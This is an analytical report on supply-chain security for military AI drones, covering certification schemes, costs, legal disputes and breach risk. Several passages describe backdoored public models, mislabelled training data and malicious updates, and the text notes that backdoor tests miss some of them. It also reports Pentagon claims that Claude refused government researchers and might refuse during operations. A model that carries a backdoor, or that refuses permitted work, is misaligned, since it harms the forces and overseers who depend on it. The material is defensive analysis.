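If the army makes its main contractor perfectly secure and ignores the other 39 firms, the chance of a breach falls only from 55.4 to 54.5 percent. Halving the risk at every supplier lowers it to 33 percent, and so does halving the number of suppliers. This is the basic argument for rules that cover the whole chain.

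In reality the breaches are not independent, because many suppliers use the same software. Suppose half of each firm's risk comes from one shared library. An attacker corrupts the library in one year out of a hundred and reaches all 40 firms, and each firm has a separate risk of 1 percent. The chance of at least one breach is then:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99^40 ≈ 34 percent

The average number of breached suppliers is still about 0.8 a year. But 40 independent firms would almost never all be breached in the same year, while firms that share a library would all be breached together about once a century. Attackers also choose when to strike, and a state that had corrupted such a library might wait until the first day of a war to use it.

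Many breaches never reach the weapon. The false Vector update, for example, never got onto the drones. If *r* is the share of breaches that do reach the weapon, the formula becomes:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *rp*)^*n*

If *r* is one in ten, the yearly chance falls from 55 to 7.7 percent, but the cumulative chance over ten years of service is still 55 percent.

The suppliers also differ in how much harm they can do. A firm that makes propellers has no access to the model, while the firm that writes the edge device's firmware can change everything the drone reports. An army with a limited budget should therefore start with the firms that can alter the data, the weights or the updates, however small their contracts.

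### Assuming that an attacker will get in

An alternative is to assume that some supplier will fail and try to stop the intruder from getting any further, which lowers *r* instead of *p* in the formula. If separating systems cuts *r* from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the yearly chance of harm to the drone falls from 7.7 to 0.8 percent. Halving every supplier's risk would only lower it to 3.9 percent.

The best-known version is zero trust. Older networks tend to give broad access to anyone already inside. Under zero trust, the system checks who is asking for each file or program, and from which device, and grants only the access that person needs. A labeller could open today's batch of aerial images but not the model's weights. In the US Army's NGC2 prototype, by contrast, any authorised user could open all the data. The Pentagon adopted a zero trust strategy in November 2022 and set a deadline of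 the end of September 2027 for the whole department to reach a basic level of zero trust.

As part of the same approach, an army can keep the network where it trains its models separate from the one that sends out updates. It can also practise working without the software so that it can fall back on other tools, as Ukraine did with landlines after the attack on its satellite modems.

Containment also has limits. It does not protect secret images on a labelling contractor's computers, because a thief can take them as soon as he gets in. It also does little against malicious code that arrives by the approved route, like version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, which the company's own release system built and signed during the second attack, in October 2026. A drone without a data link cannot check with a server in mid-flight, so it has to rely on whatever it carried at take-off.

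Most rules combine the two approaches because the risk depends on the product of *p* and *r*. Halving both cuts the risk to about a quarter, and usually costs less than halving one of them twice. Contracts can lower *p* at firms outside the army's control, while the army can lower *r* on its own networks.

### How the Pentagon certifies its suppliers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking whether contractors protect its unclassified information. Its three levels depend on how sensitive that information is. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* gives technical drawings and specifications as examples of "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), the category that triggers Level 2.

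| Level | Information the firm handles | Security requirements | Who checks, under the original plan | Who checks during the 2026 pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 basic ones | The firm itself, every year | The firm itself |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from the NIST standard SP 800-171 | The firm itself or an accredited outside assessor, every three years | The firm itself |
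| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programmes | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors | Contracts may not require this level |

A Level 2 assessor reads the firm's documents, interviews staff and tests its systems to check, for instance, whether only authorised people can open the drawings, whether the firm logs what they do, and whether it has a plan for an intrusion. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it fails. If it has at least 88 points and the remaining gaps are minor enough, it can get a conditional certificate and then has 180 days to close them.

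The rules also apply to subcontractors, and the level each one needs depends on the information it receives. If the drone's main contractor sends aerial images marked as CUI to a labelling firm, that firm needs Level 2 as well. A subcontractor that sees only ordinary contract information needs Level 1. The main contractor has to check that a subcontractor has the required level before awarding it the subcontract.

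This can be hard to apply on a factory floor. At a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026, Allison Giddens of the manufacturer Win-Tech said that firms doing specialised work such as heat treatment need the full engineering drawing, because removing the sensitive parts would remove details they need. If those firms cannot meet the requirements, the main supplier may lose them, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Witnesses also complained that officials mark too much information as CUI, so firms end up securing whole data packages because of a few pages.

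### The phase that did not begin in November

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. The first, which required self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. The second, which required outside assessments for Level 2, was due to begin on 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and all later ones, arguing that the cost of compliance was driving innovative firms out of the defence industry (MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*).

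The suspension removed the outside check but left contractors' duties in place. They still have to meet the 110 requirements where their contracts require it, report their scores and notify the Pentagon quickly of cyber incidents. The government can still conduct some assessments itself. A firm that reports a false score risks prosecution under the False Claims Act, and Mondaq's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that this risk has grown because the self-assessment is now the main check. The threat of a lawsuit may deter lying, but it does not help an honest firm find a weakness it has overlooked in its own network.

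SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. Most responses came from firms that the rules affect, so the support is unsurprising. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the scheme should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Hannan-Jones made the same objection to yearly audits. In October the task force reviewing CMMC outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the scheme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). One witness at the November hearing said the task force also saw clearer marking of CUI as the best way to reduce the number of firms that bear the cost. The second phase was still on hold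 at the time of the hearing.

Many firms are continuing their CMMC work despite the Phase 2 pause. In a survey by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, most respondents either had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin earns money from these assessments, and firms that had given up may have been less likely to answer.

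### AI security in the US defence act for 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address tampering with models, model files that run code when opened, model extraction, prompt injection and supply chain attacks. It must also cover testing, monitoring and staff training. A report to Congress was due by 31 August.

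Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The protected technology includes a model's weights and the data, methods and software used to develop it. The framework must address insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, and the Pentagon may write it into contracts. The department must also weigh these measures against their cost and the delays they cause. A firm that only labels data might argue that it does not develop, deploy, store or host AI, so whether the framework covers it will depend largely on how the contract clauses treat subcontractors.

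The deadlines have passed, but that is poor evidence that contractors have changed anything, because a department can adopt a policy on time and take years to turn it into contract clauses. Congress also wanted the supplier framework to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, but the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments less than a month after the June deadline. If the Pentagon attaches AI requirements to CMMC now, suppliers will temporarily assess their own compliance on a subject that many of them barely know.

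Other instructions in 2026 emphasised speed. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", as part of a strategy to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". An army can buy AI quickly and still require records of who labelled its images, but people writing contracts under pressure may well leave out requirements that are not yet in the template.

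### British certification and Secure by Design

Britain's Ministry of Defence assesses the cyber risk of each contract and assigns it a level from 0 to 3. The supplier then has to meet the matching requirements in Defence Standard 05-138, which range from a few at Level 0 to 144 at Level 3. A contract condition called DEFCON 658 requires suppliers to assess their own subcontracts and pass the duties on to their subcontractors.

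Until recently, suppliers mainly showed this by filling in a questionnaire for each contract. In 2025 the ministry and IASME, a certification company, introduced Defence Cyber Certification, under which an independent assessor checks the whole organisation against one of the four levels. The certificate lasts three years, with a check each year, and the firm can use it for several bids. It builds on Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers basics such as firewalls, software updates and control of user accounts. Certification was voluntary at first, but Britain was encouraging outside assessment at about the time the Pentagon stepped back from requiring it.

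Secure by Design covers what the ministry buys or builds, while certification covers the firm that supplies it. From 2023, Secure by Design replaced an accreditation system in which specialists approved a finished product, often at the end of a project when changes were expensive. The people responsible for a programme now have to manage its cyber risk from the first plans until the equipment leaves service, and managing the supply chain is one of the seven principles they follow. For the drone, that means deciding before the first order who will supply security fixes during its years in the depot.

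The weakness of Secure by Design is that a programme team under pressure to deliver on time now judges risks that an independent accreditor used to judge. The approach works only if the team has enough specialists and someone outside the team can object.

### What general rules miss in models and training data

NIST wrote the standard behind CMMC Level 2 to keep sensitive information confidential on contractors' computers, but an attacker may be able to change a model without breaching confidentiality. The table applies the Level 2 requirements to attacks described earlier.

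| Attack | What Level 2 contributes | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies the aerial images with a stolen password | Stronger logins, logs and encryption | Little, if the firm does all of this well |
| A labeller marks tanks as trucks | A named account with limited access | Nobody has to check the labels |
| A downloaded public model contains a backdoor | Scans for malicious code | The backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so the scan finds nothing |
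| An attacker corrupts a free code library | Scans and software updates | The library's authors have no contract with the army and so no duties |
| The enemy paints stripes on its trucks | Nothing | The model has to cope with the new pattern |

A firm can therefore score 110 out of 110 and still deliver a poisoned detector. Part of the problem is that the level a firm must meet depends on the information it receives, not on what it can change. A small company that writes image software for the drone without seeing any CUI may need only Level 1, even though its code runs alongside the model's weights.

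Incident reporting has a similar gap. US contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, but if a drone starts to fail to detect one type of launcher, the crew will probably blame the weather or the camera, and nobody will file a report. Retraining creates another gap, because a certificate for a company's network lasts three years, while the company may replace the model every month.

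AI-specific rules can close some of these gaps by requiring suppliers to record who provided and labelled each image, have a second firm label a sample, and test every retrained version before release. Britain's voluntary code of practice for AI security, published in January 2025, includes measures like these, and the Ministry of Defence has had its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, since late 2024. Rules can also require a test for backdoors, but the TrojAI programme found no test that reliably detects them all. Requiring records that let the army trace and retrain a suspect model would be more useful.

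### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the two failed to agree on how the armed forces could use the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict or change the model during a war. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during operations. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions and had become increasingly hostile in the press. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) replied that operational decisions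 belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. Anthropic also told the court that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

The Pentagon acted under two laws, and the courts have so far split over them. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The judge found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

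On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers at a government agency. According to the California ruling, that agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to solve the problem.

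The second designation remains in force. Contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in their government work and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Hegseth had also announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, but the government later backed away from that in court (JD Supra, *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

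None of this is evidence of a cyber compromise. Neither Michael's memo, as the California court describes it, nor the law firms' accounts of the appeal mention an intruder, a stolen file or a tampered model. The designation therefore should not be counted as an attack on military AI, whichever side is right about the law.

The Pentagon's broader worry still has some technical basis, because a developer could hide a backdoor in a model before delivery and the buyer's tests might miss it. That risk applies to every AI company whose models the armed forces use. A supplier can also refuse to renew a contract or insist on terms the army will not accept. The army can prepare for that by having a second supplier and a tested way of switching between models, which would also help if an attacker disabled the model in use.

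## What the security costs and how the end user pays

Most of the precautions described so far, such as having a second supplier, cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppliers usually pay for their own security first and recover the money through what they charge the armed force. The armed force also faces practical drawbacks, such as drones that arrive late or fly less far.

### Costs at each stage

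Few of these costs have official prices. The table combines published figures with rough calculations from invented wages and prices.

| Stage | What the money buys | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetted data | A second firm labels the same images | $200,000 for a million images |
| Protected computing | Error correction on graphics cards, which slows AI programs by 3 to 10 percent | $30,000 to $100,000 more for every $1 million of rented computing |
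| Secure hardware | A chip that stores keys and checks the software | $250,000 for 50,000 drones, at $5 each |
| Testing | A red team that attacks the system | $12.6 million for DARPA's three known SABER contracts |
| Certification | An outside assessment of one small supplier | About $100,000 every three years (official estimate) |
| Monitoring | Staff and software that watch the network | Part of $4.1 million a year for a large firm at the highest level (official estimate) |
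| Updates | Inspection of each drone after an update | $100,000 for 5,000 drones |
| Recovery | Backups, or retraining if they fail | From an hour's computing for a small detector to $78 million for a model like GPT-4 |

The labelling figure assumes 2.4 boxes per image, ten seconds per box and $30 an hour. The inspection figure assumes 20 minutes per drone and $60 an hour. The SABER contracts pay for research that the red team can reuse, so testing one finished drone should cost far less than those contracts.

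Checking the labels is a fixed cost, whether the army buys 500 drones or 50,000, but the total cost of inspections and chips rises with each drone.

### Official estimates by size of firm

The most detailed official figures are in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the department's certification scheme for suppliers. The table shows what the department expects a first assessment to cost, including the supplier's preparation.

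| Assessment | Small firm | Larger firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1, by the firm itself | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, by the firm itself | $34,277 | $43,403 |
| Level 2, by an outside assessor | $101,752 | $112,345 |

Firms pay the Level 1 cost every year. A Level 2 certificate costs a small firm $104,670 over three years and a larger firm $117,768, including the two yearly confirmations between assessments.

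The outside assessor receives only $31,234 of the small firm's $101,752, for 120 hours' work by a team of three. The firm pays more, about $45,800, to the outside computer specialists who help it prepare and take part. Most of the rest is a director's time. Larger firms use their own computer staff, at $36 to $97 an hour instead of $260 for outside specialists, so Level 1 costs them less than it costs a small firm.

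A certificate costs a larger firm only 10 percent more than it costs a smaller one, although the larger firm can spread the cost over far more work. The first assessment comes to about $5,100 per employee for a supplier with 20 employees and $56 per employee for one with 2,000.

Level 3, for the most sensitive programmes, is the only level for which the Department of Defense's estimates include the cost of the extra protection as well as the assessment. The department estimates that a larger firm would spend $21.1 million on installing the protection and $4.12 million a year on maintaining it. The assessment would add only $39,021.

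### What the estimates leave out

The Department of Defense assumed that firms had already paid for the security required at Levels 1 and 2. Contracts had included the 110 Level 2 requirements since the end of 2017, so officials did not count meeting them as a cost of the new scheme. They also left out the cost of maintaining the protection and assumed that every firm would pass on the first attempt.

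That is a defensible way to estimate the cost of a new rule, but suppliers can learn little from it about what they will have to spend, because many had not done the work the standard requires. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all of them violated the standard, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026). A firm in that position may need new login tools, encryption, a separate network for protected information and someone to run it all. One contractor paid $40,000 for a mock assessment alone, ExecutiveGov reports. A firm that fails the real assessment has to pay for another one.

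More recent surveys also suggest that much of the work remains. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, found in October 2025 that only 1 percent of contractors felt fully prepared. Cybersecurity Dive reports that contractors in CyberSheath's 2026 survey gave themselves an average score of 51, up from minus 25 in 2022. A conditional certificate requires 88. Only 63 percent said they used multifactor login, and only 48 percent said they used secure backups. CyberSheath benefits if firms feel unprepared, but firms have reason to overstate their scores, so the true average could be lower.

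The US Small Business Administration published much higher estimates when the Pentagon suspended outside assessments in July 2026. SBA (2026) put a small firm's total cost at up to $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. It gave no breakdown, and the "up to" figure reflects an expensive case rather than an average one. The scale is plausible, though, because suppliers had told Reuters that compliance was costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026).

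The two SBA figures differ by $205,200, or about a third of the higher one. If the figures are right, the suspension saves a small firm at most about a third of the cost, because the rest covers duties that remain in force. CSIS complains that some critics confuse the price of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard.

None of these figures includes the cost of measures that protect the model itself, such as a second set of labels or a test for backdoors. A firm that trains a drone's detector would have to pay for those as well.

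### How the cost reaches the armed force

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs (those the contract and procurement rules permit) and usually adds a fee. The supplier can charge some security costs directly to the contract, and it recovers shared ones, such as a company-wide login system, through overhead divided among its customers. It has to document these costs, and an official can reject any of them. According to CSIS, companies asked the Pentagon to state that the costs of renewing a certificate would be reimbursable, but it declined.

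Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier estimates its security costs and includes them in its bid. If the estimate is too low, the supplier bears the loss until the next contract. The army pays nothing extra at first, but the supplier may spend less on security or raise its next bid.

Suppose ten suppliers to the reconnaissance drone each spend $300,000 a year on security and recover all of it from this one product. The added cost per drone is:

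added cost = (10 × $300,000 / *Q*) × (1 + *m*)^*t*

*Q* is the number of drones the army buys each year, *m* is the mark-up and *t* is the number of tiers of suppliers that add it. Without a mark-up, security adds $6,000 to the price of each drone at 500 drones a year and $60 at 50,000. A mark-up of 10 percent at each of three tiers multiplies either figure by 1.1³, or 1.331, so the army pays about $7,990 or $80 per drone, about a third more than the suppliers spent.

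Whether that is affordable depends on the price of the drone and the size of the order. An extra $80 adds 16 percent to the price of a $500 attack drone. If an army orders only 500 of these drones, security costs $7,990 for each one, about sixteen times the price of the drone itself. The same $7,990 would add only 16 percent to the price of a $50,000 reconnaissance drone. Small trial orders of inexpensive drones can therefore look very expensive to secure, even when the security product would be cheap in quantity.

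The example probably overstates the cost for most suppliers. A camera maker that sells a tenth of its output to the drone programme should recover only a tenth of its $300,000 from the programme. The full mark-up also applies only to the costs of firms at the bottom of the chain, because the main contractor's costs pass through one tier instead of three.

Some of the cost is avoidable. CSIS reports that main contractors increasingly demand Level 2 from small subcontractors that do not handle protected information, in case they need it later. By official estimates, a small firm pays about $17,900 for three years at Level 1 and $104,670 for a Level 2 certificate. If the firm never receives protected information, it has spent almost $87,000 unnecessarily, not counting any new equipment.

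Keeping the information off the subcontractor's computers can also save money. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), a subcontractor that never stores, processes or sends the information on its own systems needs no assessment. A labelling firm's staff could work on the main contractor's system, where the secret images would stay. That leaves fewer copies to steal but makes the main contractor's system a more valuable target.

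The same rule exempts contracts that are only for commercial off-the-shelf products. The army gets a cheaper camera or memory card, but no evidence about the manufacturer's security.

### How much security is worth buying

Economists usually start from a model that Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, published in 2002. A firm has a chance *v* of a breach and would lose *L* if one happened, so its expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z* on security, the chance falls to *S*(*z*), and its net benefit is:

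net benefit = (*v* − *S*(*z*))*L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. How soon it reaches that point depends on the shape of *S*. One simple possibility is that each further sum *c* leaves 37 percent of the remaining risk:

*S*(*z*) = *v*e^(−*z*/*c*)

The best spending is then:

*z*\* = *c* × ln(*vL*/*c*)

Suppose the firm that trains the drone's detector has a 10 percent chance of a serious breach each year, a breach would cost it $5 million, and *c* is $100,000. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year. The first $100,000 of security prevents $316,000 of that loss, the second prevents $116,000, and the third prevents only $43,000. Under the formula, the best amount to spend is $161,000, or 32 percent of the expected loss.

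Dividing *z*\* by *vL* gives ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* is *vL*/*c*. This fraction reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37 percent, when *x* equals e (about 2.718). Gordon and Loeb found the same upper limit for two other families of functions. The mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the result to many more, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper on the model.

The limit does not hold for every function. Hausken published counterexamples that relaxed several of the original assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found one that keeps all of them and still justifies spending almost 50 percent of the expected loss. It starts from the idea that some threats disappear completely once the owner has spent a certain amount *b*:

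*S*(*z*) = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for *z* below *b*, and zero above it

The highest justified security spending, as a share of the expected loss, is ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^(*k* − 1). This share is 50 percent when *k* is 2 and approaches 100 percent as *k* falls towards 1. Values of *k* at or below 2 violate one of Gordon and Loeb's technical conditions, but Willemson considers that condition unnecessary.

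Half-finished isolation of a training network might remove only half the risk, while complete isolation removes all of it for $450,000. A firm with an expected loss of $500,000 should then pay for complete isolation, even though it costs 90 percent of that loss.

The University of Maryland's business school still offers 37 percent as a practical benchmark, and a new budgeting framework uses it (Maryland Smith Research, 2026). The figure is a useful warning against spending nearly as much on protection as the protected thing is worth, but it is a ceiling, and the best amount is often far lower. Willemson points out that nobody had shown that any of these functions matches a real threat. Armed forces also have difficulty pricing *L*, because their losses may include a failed operation or dead soldiers.

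### When the army bears most of the loss

The firm in the example counted only its own $5 million loss. If the same breach would also cost the army $45 million in grounded drones, retraining and failed missions, the total loss would be $50 million, and the best amount to spend on security would rise from $161,000 to $391,000.

| | Best for the firm alone | Best for the firm and army together |
| --- | --- | --- |
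| Spending on security | $161,000 | $391,000 |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Firm's expected loss | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Army's expected loss | $900,000 | $90,000 |

The extra $230,000 saves the army an average of $810,000 a year but the firm only $90,000. A sensible firm therefore stops at $161,000, even if it is honest and knows exactly what a breach would do to the army. Competition makes this worse under fixed-price contracts, because a rival that spends less on security can submit a lower bid, and the army can't easily see the difference in security.

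One remedy is to require every firm to reach the higher level of security. Bidders then face similar costs and pass them on in their prices, so the army pays. The rule also makes low-risk firms, such as propeller makers, overspend.

Liability would make the firm pay for the army's loss, which would give it a reason to find the cheapest protection that works. But a firm worth $5 million would go bankrupt before it paid $45 million in damages, so it has much less reason to spend on security than if it could bear the full loss. The army would also have to prove which of its 40 suppliers let the attacker in. Liability suits large main contractors better, because they can pay and can choose their subcontractors.

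The army could also pay the extra $230,000 directly and still be $580,000 better off. It would have to check that the firm spent the money on security, and some firms would take a subsidy for work they had already planned. CSIS suggests ten-year loans that small contractors could repay gradually through contract rates. It also notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover certification.

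The case for subsidy is strongest for hardware, because no small drone maker can pay for a new processor. Richard Grisenthwaite, chief architect of the chip designer Arm, told a House of Commons inquiry that designing one takes about 300 people a year and tens to hundreds of millions of pounds (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Cyber resilience of the UK's critical national infrastructure*, 2024). Britain put £70 million into the Digital Security by Design programme, alongside an initial £117 million from industry. The programme's director, John Goodacre, expected the industry share to reach about £220 million.

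The programme tested CHERI, a processor technology that blocks errors in how programs use memory. Grisenthwaite said such errors cause about 70 percent of reported software flaws. CHERI can also confine code so that a tampered library cannot read the rest of the system. In April 2024 it existed only on prototype boards. Goodacre argued for moving responsibility towards manufacturers, partly because there are far fewer manufacturers than users. One chip improvement could protect thousands of drone units that would otherwise each have to defend themselves.

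### Delay, weight and lost suppliers

Security approval can take longer than the engineering. Andrew McClure, whose firm invests in cybersecurity companies, described a company that used AI tools to finish a six-month project in two weeks and then spent a year getting certifications, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026). The faster engineering cut the total from about 18 months to 12 and a half. This is one anecdote, and McClure sees a market for tools that automate approvals, but it shows why faster programming alone may not get software to troops much sooner.

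The same delay is worse for a model that needs frequent retraining. If the enemy repaints its trucks every eight weeks and the army takes two weeks to test and approve each new detector, drones carry an outdated model for at least a quarter of the time. With a six-week approval, the drones carry it for at least three-quarters of the time. Preparing automated tests in advance is a better way to shorten the delay than dropping the checks, which would make an attack easier.

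On a small drone, extra equipment also takes away flying time. The power a hovering drone needs rises roughly with its mass to the power of 1.5, if the propellers stay the same. Take a drone that weighs 1.5 kilograms, draws 200 watts and has a 100 watt-hour battery, which lasts 30 minutes. A second camera with its own processor might add 75 grams and draw 5 watts. The drone then needs:

200 × 1.05^1.5 + 5 ≈ 220 watts

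The battery now lasts a little over 27 minutes, so at 60 kilometres an hour the drone flies almost three kilometres less. A chip that only stores keys weighs a few grams, so the army can use signed software on even the smallest drones without noticeably reducing their range.

Certification also requires assessors, and there are too few of them. SBA warned that about 100 would have to serve more than 120,000 small businesses. The 100 seems to refer to assessment organisations, since CSIS counts 92 organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. Poireault reports a lower estimate of roughly 80,000 firms that would need the second phase. By the official estimate, assessing one small firm takes three assessors a week each. At that rate, all 633 assessors working without a break could assess about 10,500 firms a year. They would need more than seven years to assess 80,000 firms, but each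 certificate lasts only three years.

Some firms may leave defence work instead of waiting. Butzel's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report* lists this among the risks in GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit of the scheme. SBA says the costs caused many firms to leave or consider leaving, and some suppliers told Reuters they were reconsidering. Neither SBA nor Reuters gives a count, and their statements mix firms that left with firms that were only considering it. Firms that want cheaper rules also have reason to say they might leave.

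New suppliers need the required certification status when the Department of Defense awards the contract, and the department rejected a request to give them more time. A newcomer therefore has to spend the money before it knows whether it will win, while an established contractor may already have a certificate.

AI companies are especially likely to be in this position. A witness told the House of Commons Defence Committee that 75 to 80 percent of companies in the British AI sector were small enterprises or start-ups, and that fewer than one start-up in five lasted four years. The committee also heard that such firms struggled to get security clearance for their staff. A year's wait for approval may take up a quarter or more of a start-up's life, and the company may no longer exist when the army needs a security update.

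Fewer suppliers give an attacker fewer places to get in, but the firms that leave over cost are not necessarily the least secure. The remaining firms can charge more, and the army has fewer alternatives if one of them is breached.

### Cheap drones that share one flaw

The argument for accepting weaker security in cheap drones is that an army loses most of them within a few flights anyway. Suppose a basic attack drone costs $500 and full protection adds $100. For $600,000, the army can buy 1,200 basic drones or 1,000 protected ones. Even if the protection works perfectly, buying it leaves the army with more working drones on average only if attacks would disable more than a sixth of the basic ones. The House of Commons Defence Committee made the related point that military advantage increasingly comes from cheaper equipment that armed forces can develop and revise quickly.

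The average number of working drones is misleading when all the drones share one flaw. If each of the 1,200 basic drones has an independent 5 percent chance each year of being disabled by an attack, the army will have between about 1,125 and 1,155 working drones in almost every year. If there is instead a 5 percent chance each year that one malicious update disables all of them, the average is still 1,140, but the army has all 1,200 in 19 years out of 20 and none in the other. An enemy could also choose when that year comes by saving the update for a war.

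The army can avoid much of this danger cheaply, because the measures that protect a whole fleet have mostly fixed costs. An isolated server for building updates, well-guarded signing keys and staged releases might cost $500,000 a year, or $10 per drone for a fleet of 50,000. Tamper sensors or a second camera add to the price of every drone and mainly protect the drone that carries them, so they are the part to leave off a $500 drone.

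An army can also split its drone fleet evenly between two designs, each with its own software. If each design has an independent 5 percent chance of a fleet-wide failure, the chance of losing every drone falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. But the chance of losing at least half of them nearly doubles, to 9.75 percent, and the army must maintain two sets of software. That is a good trade if half the fleet can still carry out the mission.

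A cheap drone should also not carry anything that an expensive drone's security depends on. If both carry the same detector, an enemy who recovers the cheap drone can study the model used in both, so the army needs to either use a different model in the cheap drone or protect the weights equally well in both.

The drone's price is also a poor measure of the harm a flaw can do. If an attack drone has been altered to mistake a civilian bus for a military truck, it can kill the passengers whether it cost $500 or $50,000. Even if an army accepts that the enemy will read the model in a cheap drone, it still has to prevent anyone from changing what that model treats as a target.
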